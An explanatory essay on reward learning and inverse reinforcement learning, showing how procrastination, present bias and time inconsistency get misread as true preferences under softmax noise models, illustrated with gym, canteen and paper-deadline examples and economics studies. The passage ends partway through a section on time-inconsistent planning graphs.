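# Human irrationalities that cannot be modelled as true preferences plus noise: procrastination, time inconsistency and addiction

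## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what counts as noise

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does or says. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to the actions and outcomes the person wants more. Reward learning from observed actions is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the search is for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

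Most of these methods assume that people have stable preferences, usually act on them, and otherwise make random mistakes. Procrastination, addiction and plans that people abandon when the time comes to act fit this assumption badly. Someone who puts off a paper or lights another cigarette repeatedly departs from a stated wish in the same direction, and often wishes they didn't. A method based on this assumption tends to infer that the person prefers to delay or smoke.

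These methods are widely used. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name Google Maps as the largest published application of IRL they know of. Its engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent on a global measure of quality. Chatbot developers rely on a closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer.

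### From actions back to wants

In IRL, a person at each moment is in a state $s$ (where they are, what is in front of them, how long remains until a deadline) and takes an action $a$. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each state. Because an action also affects what comes next, the choice depends on each action's value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. The learner has a record of the states and actions but never observes $R$.

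Bayes' rule leads from the record to the reward function. The learner starts with a set of candidates and a prior probability for each, then shifts probability towards the candidates under which the observed actions were likely:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Psychology enters through the last factor. To work out how likely an action is under a given reward function, the learner needs a behavioural model, meaning a rule that turns wants into behaviour. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action available. It is brittle, since a single slip rules out the true reward function altogether. Most researchers therefore allow for slips, and the most common way to do so is the noise model, also known as Boltzmann or softmax rationality:

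$$P(a \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, Q(s,a)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent of the time at $\beta = 3$. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is much of the formula's appeal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two formal justifications for the formula. Among the distributions that match certain features of the observed behaviour, this one assumes the least, and it also describes a chooser who must spend energy to find out which option is best.

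The same rule underlies RLHF. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write it out for a rater who compares two answers, and point out that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from the rater's real preference as uniform random noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit, a standard model of choice between two alternatives.

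### Ten lunches

Suppose a canteen sells soup and chips, and a learner has to work out which of them a regular customer prefers. Either soup is worth 1 to him and chips 0, or the reverse. The learner initially treats these two possibilities as equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1.

On Monday he takes soup. A soup-lover does that with probability 0.73 and a chips-lover with probability 0.27, so the odds that he prefers soup move to 2.72 to 1. Every further bowl of soup multiplies the odds by 2.72 (the number $e$), and every plate of chips divides them by the same amount. After ten lunches, eight of soup and two of chips, the chips have cancelled two of the soups, so the odds are $e^6$, about 403 to 1, or a probability of 99.75 per cent. After a hundred lunches in the same proportion, they pass $10^{26}$ to 1. The learner never has to explain the individual plates of chips, because they average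 out.

The learner does not need the right value of $\beta$ to rank the options. The record of lunches fixes only the product of $\beta$ and the gap in value, which is about 1.39 for a customer who takes soup eight times in ten. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ will put the gap at 1.39, one that assumes $\beta = 2$ will put it at 0.69, and both will rank soup first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to long sequences of actions, where a demonstrator who is noisier or steadier than the learner assumes behaves exactly like one whose rewards are all multiplied by the same number. Misjudging the amount of noise is therefore a fairly benign error, provided that the behaviour being treated as noise really is noise.

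### Why a learner needs a theory of mistakes

None of this is necessary if the aim is only to copy the customer. A program that orders soup eight days in ten and chips on the other two reproduces his behaviour without any assumptions about what he likes. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this distinction for IRL in general in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An inferred reward function can be false about the person and still be useful for imitation, but it has to be as accurate as possible if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

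To do better than the person it learns from, an assistant needs a faithful model of that person's mistakes. If the person wants soup but sometimes orders chips, the assistant should order soup every day, which requires it to class the chips as mistakes. In an essay on inferring goals, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought". A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only lets the assistant mimic the person, he argued, so any improvement has to come from modelling what the person gets wrong.

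The formula does not settle whether the chips were mistakes. Rawat and Rust compare IRL with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that has estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, and show that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics. The econometricians derive the softmax formula for people who never err. On each occasion, something the observer cannot see, such as a burnt smell from the soup or a skipped breakfast, shifts the value of the options, and the person picks the best one. In the first Bayesian version of IRL, the same formula represents failures to optimise. For a one-off choice such as lunch, the two readings give identical probabilities, so no number of observed lunches could decide between them. The choice of reading still affects what an assistant should do. On the econometricians' reading, an assistant that insists on soup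 every day overrides a good choice two days in ten.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

A learner is misspecified when the process that produced the behaviour is not among those it considers. This can happen even when the person shows no weakness of will. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. A learner may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password intends to reset it every week.

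*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a misspecified behavioural model still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own, so the calculation itself does not reveal the error. Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one that identifies the goal but gets some detail of her plan wrong may well be less accurate.

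*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, while the noise model tolerates many kinds. This advantage does not extend to errors about time. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild mistake about the discount factor, the rate at which a person marks down later rewards, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also doubt that anyone will ever build a behavioural model free of misspecification, because a complete account of how preferences become behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

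The objection that human error doesn't fit the noise model is about a decade old. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) objected that people depart from the optimum systematically, through false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time, and they built a learner that infers these biases together with the preferences. Christiano, and later Steinhardt and Evans, treated the problem as an obstacle to giving AI systems human values. In their 2026 review, Rawat and Rust describe two fields that have grown enormously in scale but still mostly assume a rational chooser. They cite AlphaZero, a program that beats any human at chess or Go, as evidence that people are not perfect optimisers, and they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

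### Telling a systematic irrationality from noise

*Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling human investors, divides departures from the optimum into random errors and systematic deviations. Four signs suggest that a deviation is systematic: the person errs in one direction, the errors are correlated over time, more data strengthen the wrong conclusion, and the person regrets the behaviour or pays to prevent it.

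Random noise can explain occasional mistakes, but not a consistent bias towards the worse option. When there are two options and $\beta$ is above zero, the better one is always more likely to be chosen, so a person who makes only random mistakes will choose it more than half the time in the long run. A person with a systematic bias may choose the worse option every time. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. No value of $\beta$ makes a long record of daily smoking likely for someone who values quitting more. The learner can fit the record only by inferring that the smoker prefers to smoke.

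The noise model also assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another, which they are not. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter with three routes to work, of which route B is the shortest. She takes route A four days in a row. If the learner already knows her reward function and cannot revise it, the noise model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first, because it assumes that her past actions have no bearing on the next one. A person who had watched her would predict route A. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute such consistency to stable biases, muscle memory and limits on computation, among other things. A learner that can revise the reward function could instead infer that she likes route A.

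Another canteen customer intends to eat soup and tells his colleagues so every morning, but the chips are at the front of the queue and he takes them eight days in ten. More data makes the learner more confident that he prefers chips. The same calculation as before, with soup and chips swapped, gives odds of 403 to 1 after ten lunches and more than $10^{26}$ to 1 after a hundred. Letting the learner estimate $\beta$ as well doesn't help, because a customer who preferred soup would take chips at most half the time, however noisy his choices were.

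Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how treating bias as noise harms inference. They simulated people with known reward functions and known biases in small artificial environments, then ran exact Bayesian inference on the resulting behaviour. When the learner treated a biased person as noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps he plans ahead, and the learner takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there is nothing to check the inferred one against.

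This mark can also appear without temptation. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers raters who compare answers with limited attention, so that some large differences in quality are hard to notice. Suppose answer A is the best, B the second best and C the worst, and that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C (the advantage is real but subtle), and 88 per cent prefer B to C, where the difference is obvious. The majority is right on every pair, yet the standard reward model, fitted to an unlimited supply of such votes, ranks B above A because B's clear win over C raises its score so much. Equally weak attention on all three comparisons would only have shrunk the scores by a common factor, as a wrong $\beta$ does.

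Regret and prevention, unlike the pattern of choices itself, are evidence from outside the disputed choices. If the customer simply liked chips, his choices would also favour one option, persist from day to day and form a clearer pattern with every lunch. To call his habit an error, an observer needs some other sign of what he wants, such as his remarks in the morning or an action he takes beforehand. Evans and colleagues describe Beth, who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop where she expects to give in. The detour takes extra time, and she gains nothing from it unless she wants to avoid her own later choice.

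Regret and willingness to pay to remove an option are imperfect evidence of systematic error, because random slips can lead to both. Someone who knows that his hand is unsteady may regret his spills and pay for a lid on his cup. But the noise model limits how much he should pay. If someone who prefers soup accidentally takes chips at 27% of lunches, at a loss of 1 each time, he should pay no more than 0.27 per lunch to have chips taken off the menu. Systematic errors can also occur without regret. For example, a rater who overlooks a subtle flaw in an answer may never learn of the mistake.

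## A gym membership that goes unused: preferences that reverse as the moment comes near

Many people join a gym intending to go several times a week and then hardly go. Whether a learner inferred that they value exercise would depend on whether it saw only their contracts or only how they spent their evenings. Economists usually explain both the joining and the not going through discounting, which means giving less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. Most forms of discounting allow time inconsistency, in which a person can prefer exercising next Tuesday to staying at home, but prefer staying at home when Tuesday comes, without having learned anything new.

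### Discount functions and Strotz's result

A discount function $d(t)$ is the weight a person gives now to something that arrives after a delay of $t$ periods. To value a plan, the person multiplies each cost and benefit by the weight for its delay and adds up the results. Three functions dominate the literature:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{exponential:}\quad & d(t)=\gamma^t\\
\text{hyperbolic:}\quad & d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}\\
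\text{quasi-hyperbolic:}\quad & d(0)=1,\qquad d(t)=\beta\,\delta^t \ \text{ for } t\ge 1
\end{aligned}
$$

Under exponential discounting, each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens. With $k=1$ the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first period of delay halves the value of a reward, while the tenth reduces it by only 9 per cent. The quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta function multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a present-bias factor, $\beta$, as well as discounting it exponentially. A person whose $\beta$ is below 1 has present bias. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that measures reliability in the noise model.

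In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz proved that only exponential discounting is consistent over time. When everything in two plans comes $n$ periods closer, an exponential discounter multiplies every weight by the same number, $1/\gamma^n$, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. A hyperbolic discounter's weights do not shrink at a constant rate. With $k=1$, she gives a reward one period away half the weight of an immediate one, but gives a reward eleven periods away 92 per cent of the weight of one ten periods away. If she can have 6 units in ten periods or 10 units in eleven, she prefers to wait for the 10. Ten periods later, when she can have the 6 units immediately, she takes them, because the 10 are now worth only 5 to her. Any discount function whose rate is not constant produces such a reversal for some pair of rewards.

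Most IRL methods nevertheless assume exponential discounting (Skalse and Abate, 2025, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*).

### Three people at the gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an example. Someone can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise, which has a reward of −16 because of the effort, or go home, which has a reward of 0. If she exercises, she later receives a reward of 30 from the benefits. She discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$.

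At the front desk, the effort is one step away and the benefit two, so buying and exercising is worth

$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=-1-8+10=1.$$

Going home is worth 0, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once she has bought the membership, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth

$$-16+\frac{30}{2}=-16+15=-1,$$

and she would rather go home. The effort and the benefit are the same size as before. Moving one step closer doubled the weight on the effort and raised the weight on the benefit by only half.

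What she does depends on how she responds to her coming change of mind, as well as on her discount function. A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person does not foresee the change, so she buys the membership expecting to use it, then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, making the membership a pure loss of 1, so she never buys it. With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. Skalse and Abate leave open which type best describes real people. They also prove limits on what a learner can infer from such people's behaviour, however much of it the learner sees.

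Suppose each of them faces the same choice every month for a year, and a learner observes what they do. The learner assumes consistent preferences plus noise, is given the fee as a cost of 1, and has to infer what a workout is worth to each person. It infers that the resolute person values a workout at more than the fee, which matches her plan, but it misses her struggle each month to go through with it. It infers that a workout isn't worth the fee to the sophisticated person, as it would for someone with no interest in fitness. Yet she would have liked to pay the fee and exercise, and didn't because she couldn't rely on herself to exercise after paying.

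This learner has no good explanation for the naive person's record. If she dislikes workouts, buying the membership only loses her the fee, so under the noise model she would buy it less than half the time. If she likes workouts enough to justify the fee, she would exercise more than half the time. The closest fit is that she loathes exercise so much that the fee is trivial by comparison, so she buys memberships more or less at random. Even then, the probability of twelve purchases in a row is about 1 in 4,096. A learner that can also attach a reward to the purchase itself would infer that she enjoys being a member and dislikes exercising, which fits all twelve months perfectly. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would renew her membership every month and keep her evenings free of workouts.

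A commitment device is a restriction or penalty that a person places on her own later choices. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for any member who goes home without exercising. Under this contract, going home is worth −2 at the door and exercising is worth −1, so she exercises. At the front desk the plan is still worth 1, since she expects never to incur the penalty. The sophisticated person will therefore buy the membership with the penalty but not without it. The naive person sees no use for the penalty because she expects to exercise anyway, and someone with consistent preferences doesn't need it.

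### What gym members did

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Staff swiped each member's card at every visit, so the records show how often people came as well as what they signed up for. At the two larger clubs, members could pay a monthly fee, usually between $70 and $85, with a contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Anyone could instead buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

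The 866 people who started on a monthly contract without an employer subsidy paid about $75 a month in their first six months and went an average of 4.4 times a month. That came to just over $17 a visit, compared with $10 a visit with the pass. Four in five would have saved money with the pass. Members who had joined early enough to have a long record paid roughly $1,400 each over their whole membership, about $614 more than they would have with the pass.

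Many monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, they let 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and cancellation, which cost them $187 in fees, although they only had to send a letter or tell staff at the desk. One in five waited at least four months. Monthly members paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after a year.

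DellaVigna and Malmendier compare nine explanations. Some people may dislike paying by the visit, or enjoy feeling virtuous as members, which is the explanation the learner in the example settled on. Either could explain the high price per visit but not the difference in renewals, since an annual contract should make a member feel at least as virtuous as a monthly one. Sophisticated present bias explains part of the pattern, because a flat fee makes each further visit free and so works as a mild commitment device. But a sophisticated member would cancel promptly. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that if she would save a dollar a day by switching, she would delay less than 15 days, even with a present-bias factor as low as 0.5. A naive member with a factor of 0.7, who keeps expecting to cancel soon, would take more than 60 days, which is about the delay found in the records.

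Other explanations besides naive present bias also fit the evidence. Members may overestimate how efficient they will be at both workouts and paperwork, which predicts the same behaviour without any lapse of self-control. Pressure from sales staff could also explain much of it. The direct evidence of overconfidence is limited too. Health club users whom the researchers interviewed in a Californian shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the average in the records, but the records covered different people. Evidence from another gym does compare the same people's plans with their visits. New members there planned three visits a week, started at two, and were down to one by the end of the second month.

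The study also shows that inferences from choices can be wrong. An analyst who saw only the contracts and assumed that people predict their own behaviour correctly would have concluded that monthly members exercise at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that this conclusion would have exaggerated the health benefits of gym enrolment.

### How large present bias is

Gym records show what people chose, but not how the same choice looked to them in advance. Experiments can ask a person to make the same decision twice, once in advance and once when the moment comes. Many early experiments used money, which is convenient but not ideal, because people may not enjoy it on the day they receive it. Someone who receives $20 today can spend it later, and someone who will receive it next month may be able to borrow and spend now. Work avoids this problem because people feel the effort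 as they do it.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore ran an experiment over several weeks in which participants divided tedious tasks between dates, along with a companion study using money. They found very little time inconsistency in the choices about money and considerably more in the choices about work. In a more recent online experiment, Cerrone and her co-authors asked people over three days how many transcription tasks they would do at various rates of pay, and paid everyone on the last day. Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was for the same day than when it was for a later one. When asked to predict their own choices, they predicted a drop of 10 per cent. On average, then, they foresaw about three quarters of their change of mind, which makes them neither naive nor fully sophisticated.

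*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting of striking results, puts the present-bias factor at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). The bias was weaker for effort than for things people consume. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers 220 estimates, all from experiments in which people split a budget between an earlier and a later date. Many of the studies' results were consistent with zero bias, but where there was a clear bias, it was towards the present. The type of reward explained most of the differences between studies, though less so after a correction for selective reporting.

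These averages imply much weaker present bias than the gym example, where the reversal would need a present-bias factor of about 0.5. Present bias of average size leaves most good plans intact. With a factor of 0.75 and no other discounting, someone facing an effort of 16 would plan to go through with it for any later benefit above 16, but will do so only if the benefit is above 21.3. They therefore abandon only the plans whose benefit exceeds the effort by less than a third. For money, with a factor of 0.938, the margin is less than 7 per cent.

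Laboratory experiments may understate the effect, however. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a delay of a few hours before the "immediate" task substantially weakened present bias. Uncertainty also seems to matter. Experimenters often collect many choices from each participant and carry out one at random, so no single choice is sure to have consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain. For someone deciding whether to enter a gym, the consequence is both certain and immediate.

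### Reversals without a change in preference

All of this evidence concerns what people choose, and an entirely patient person who saw the future poorly could make the same choices. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) explain how in *Myopia and Discounting*. Laibson raises this objection even though his own earlier work did much to establish the quasi-hyperbolic model of present bias.

Their person cares about the future as much as the present but has to estimate what future events will be worth to her. She imagines the event and gets a signal, which equals its true value $u$ plus a random error. The errors average zero, but their variance grows in proportion to the delay, because distant events are harder to imagine. She also knows roughly what events of this sort are usually worth: on average $\mu$, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The rational way to combine the two is to lean on the signal when it is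 precise and on the usual value when it is vague. Her average estimate of an event at delay $t$ is then

$$\mu + D(t)\,(u-\mu), \qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance that each period of delay adds to the error. If the usual value is zero, the average estimate is simply $D(t)\,u$. This is hyperbolic discounting, with $\alpha$ in place of $k$, in someone who does not discount at all.

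With $\alpha=1$ this reproduces every number in the gym example. From the front desk, an effort of 16 looks on average like 8 and a benefit of 30 looks like 10, so she buys. At the door, the effort looks like the full 16 and the benefit still looks like only 15, so on average she prefers to go home. But to a patient person the whole plan is worth $-1-16+30=13$. On this account, she underestimates the gain from exercising both times, and she is mistaken at the door to prefer going home.

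On this account, part of what looks like present bias would come from random errors in people's forecasts, whereas in the noise model the random errors are in the choice itself. People sensibly respond to errors in their forecasts by moving their estimates of distant outcomes towards what is ordinary. This produces a systematic bias, which does not average out.

Some evidence supports this account. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment with monkeys, which seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen but showed very little discounting when the same choice took the form of foraging. A failure to understand the abstract task can explain this difference more easily than a change in time preference can. In their work on complexity and hyperbolic discounting, Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea gave people valuation problems that required much the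 same calculation as a delayed payment but involved no delay. They found a nearly identical hyperbolic pattern, which impatience cannot have caused because nobody had to wait. But their tasks involved money, where present bias is weakest, so the result may not apply to people who have to do tedious work this afternoon. Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight to operate alongside present bias, not to replace it.

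On another account, the reversal is rational, because a person who waits for a reward may lose it through death, a broken promise or a change in circumstances. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to such hazards and to the rate at which rewards grow with waiting. An observer cannot tell slow growth in a reward from steep discounting of it. But mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than the rates researchers measure, so other hazards would have to account for most of the discounting. It is hard to name one that could apply to an hour at the gym on Tuesday but not to the same hour considered a week earlier.

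How an assistant should help depends on which of these accounts is correct. If the member has present bias, her two judgements conflict and the assistant has to decide which to serve. If she underestimates a distant benefit, it should describe the benefit more vividly and let her choose. Gabaix and Laibson cite a programme that explained to older American workers what they would gain by claiming their state pension later, and reduced early retirement by four percentage points. If she is responding correctly to a real risk, the assistant should leave her alone.

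### What demand for commitment can show

We can tell the accounts apart by looking at whether people want to commit themselves. A member who knows she has present bias has a reason to sign the contract with the penalty, since it stops her later self from spoiling a good plan. Someone whose only trouble is poor foresight has a reason to refuse, because she expects to judge the workout more clearly on Tuesday than she does now and would rather decide then. Gabaix and Laibson accordingly predict that the people in their model will systematically reverse their choices but will not want commitment.

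Some people choose to restrict their own future choices. Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a binding commitment to the division of work they had chosen in advance, and found that those who showed present bias about work were more likely to want it. The best-known field trial took place in the Philippines, where Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank and published their results in 2006. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that barred withdrawals until a date or savings target the client had set. The account had no other advantage, yet 202 of the clients, or 28 per cent, opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in a control group. Perfectly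 patient people who merely foresaw the future imprecisely would have had no reason to lock their money away from themselves, although a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for loans.

We learn much less about the 72 per cent who declined. They may have had no present bias, been naive about it, or known about it and still wanted access to their money in an emergency. A penalty is unattractive to someone who expects to break the rule occasionally anyway. So a learner that treated refusal as proof of consistent preferences would misjudge the naive people, whose behaviour is hardest to interpret.

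Acceptance of a commitment contract is also less conclusive than it looks. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that rewarded them only if they went often, and reported in 2022 that many accepted and exercised more as a result. But the researchers also offered contracts for going less often, and about half of the people who took the first kind took the second as well, though nobody needs protection against both going too little and going too much. Some of these people must have judged the contracts with a lot of noise, or agreed to whatever the researchers suggested. When the researchers made members more aware of their own time inconsistency, demand for commitment fell, though a simple reading of the theory implies it should rise.

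People's predictions about themselves may be a better test. Someone who forecasts rationally, however poorly, cannot expect her opinion to shift in a particular direction. If she knew on Monday that the work would seem more burdensome on Wednesday, she would already take that into account. The participants in the experiment by Cerrone and her co-authors did expect such a shift. They predicted that they would do 10 per cent fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, yet still scheduled more for later days. Noise in their forecasts, of the kind Gabaix and Laibson describe, could not by itself have produced both the prediction and the schedule.

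## A paper left until the last day: procrastination

A person with a paper due next week can work on it now or leave it until tomorrow, and if she leaves it, she faces the same choice the next day. A missed evening at the gym, by contrast, is over by the next morning. If waiting until tomorrow looks better every day, she finishes the paper at the last minute or not at all. Psychologists usually define procrastination as putting off something one intended to do while expecting to be worse off for the delay. A learner that observes only actions can detect the delay but has to infer the intention.

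### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which is unpleasant and has a utility of −1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, reduced by a tiny amount for each day she delays. She can't get the reward if she works after the ninth day. The learner knows how unpleasant the work is and how much each day of delay reduces the reward, and has to infer $R$, which measures how much Alice cares about the paper. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

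Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on this record with two behavioural models. The first assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, meaning that $R$ is too small to make the work worthwhile. When she then writes the paper, its estimate of $R$ jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and estimates both how steeply Alice discounts and how much she cares. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

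The noise model mistakes procrastination for indifference. For someone who cares about the paper, a day's delay makes almost no difference, so working today and waiting until tomorrow are nearly tied. The model therefore treats each day's choice as roughly a coin toss and assigns eight waits in a row a probability of about $(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 256. For someone who doesn't care, relaxing is clearly better, and a reliable chooser will relax almost every day. Six days of waiting thus favour indifference by about 64 to 1, and eight days by about 256 to 1.

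Then Alice writes the paper. A reliable chooser who didn't care would almost never do that. With a reliability of 10 in the softmax formula and nothing to gain from the work, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. A perfectly reliable chooser who did care would have started on the first day, since waiting has a small downside and no benefit. The only explanation left in the noise model is that Alice acts more or less at random. Random actions are not evidence of what she wants, so after nine days of observation the learner's estimate of how much she cares is almost back where it started, even though she finished the paper.

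The second model allows throughout for the possibility that Alice cares about the paper but discounts hyperbolically. Someone like that would also wait for eight days, so the waiting does little to distinguish her from someone who is indifferent. Their behaviour is likely to differ only on the ninth day, when the person who cares will probably work and the indifferent person probably won't. Before then, an assistant that relied on the noise model could have done harm, for example by declining the commission on Alice's behalf on day 6.

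### One task, three people

Alice was lucky to lose so little from a day's delay. The following example varies that loss. A task takes an effort of 1 on the day a person does it. If she does it on day $t$, she receives $3-e(t-1)$ the day after, where $e$ is the loss from each day's delay. She has nine days to do it. Her present-bias factor is 1/2, so she gives everything after today half its weight, and she does not otherwise discount the future.

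On day $t$, doing the task now is worth

$$-1+\tfrac12\,[3-e(t-1)],$$

while doing it tomorrow is worth

$$\tfrac12\,[-1+3-et].$$

Working tomorrow is better by $\tfrac12(1-e)$. A person who trusts herself to work tomorrow will therefore prefer to wait, by the same margin every day, as long as a day's delay is less bad for her than the effort.

With $e=0.01$, a naive person sees a value of 0.5 in working on day 1 and 0.995 in working on day 2, so she waits. She repeats this reasoning until day 9, the last day she can work. The reward is then 2.92, which outweighs the effort even at half weight, so she does the task. This matches Alice's record. The delay has reduced her reward by only 0.08. A sophisticated person would also finish on day 9, but would have expected to do so from the start.

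With $e=0.3$, the same present bias leads to very different results:

| Person | Does the task on | Reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent (no present bias) | Day 1 | 2.0 |
| Sophisticated | Day 4 | 1.1 |
| Naive | Never | 0 |

The sophisticated person works backwards. From day 5 onwards the reward is below 2, so at half weight it is worth less than the effort. She knows she would not do the task then, which makes day 4 her last chance. On day 1, working at once is worth 0.5 to her and waiting until day 4 is worth 0.55, so she waits and does the task on day 4. The naive person puts it off again on day 4, because she believes she will do it on day 5, which looks better to her. She keeps planning to do it the next day until day 7, when even the next day's reward is smaller than the effort, and she gives up.

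All three people value the task equally. A learner that assumes noise would infer that the time-consistent person wants to do it, that the sophisticated person is less keen or rather erratic, and that the naive person is indifferent. Allowing for present bias doesn't correct the last inference, because the naive person waits on all nine days, exactly as someone who never wanted the reward would.

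A learner's model can fit a sophisticated discounter's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about her preferences. In a theoretical paper, Hyndman and Bisin (2020) consider a task that is harder on some days than others, so people wait for a day when it is easy enough. They show that sophisticated discounters behave like time-consistent people offered a smaller reward. A learner that assumes time consistency would therefore underestimate how much the task matters to them.

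In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin analysed such choices for any activity that a person must do exactly once. They say that someone procrastinates if she waits when a time-consistent person with the same long-run preferences would act. They show that when the burden of an activity is immediate, even a slight present bias can severely harm naive people, but only naive people.

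A person with a present-bias factor of $\beta$ will put off a task that takes an effort of 1 if she loses less than $(1-\beta)/\beta$ by delaying. The sophisticated person applies this limit to the whole delay, because she knows when she will do the task. The naive person applies it to one day at a time. With a factor of 0.9, the limit is 0.11. If a naive person has fifteen days and loses 0.1 with each day's delay, she will wait until the last day and lose 1.4 of the 2 she could have gained. A sophisticated person with the same bias would do the task on day 1.

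Self-knowledge is less helpful when the reward is immediate and the drawback is delayed or is a missed opportunity. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner a pleasure of 10 this year, 16 next year and 26 the year after, and her present-bias factor is again 1/2. A time-consistent owner waits for the 26. A naive owner plans to wait, but opens the bottle next year, when 16 now beats half of 26. A sophisticated owner foresees this, so she compares 10 now with half of 16 and opens the bottle immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin call doing something too soon "preproperation", and show that when rewards are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm sophisticated people but not naive ones. A learner that saw the sophisticated owner open the bottle would wrongly conclude that she prefers young wine.

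### Drawing a task as a graph

Most real tasks have several parts, and people can do them in different orders or abandon the task halfway. Kleinberg and Oren (2018), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent such a task as a graph in which the nodes are stages of progress and each link requires some effort. A naive person with present bias looks for the path to the goal that takes the least effort, but she counts the next link in full and all later links at a discount. She recalculates after each step, so she may abandon the path she had planned.

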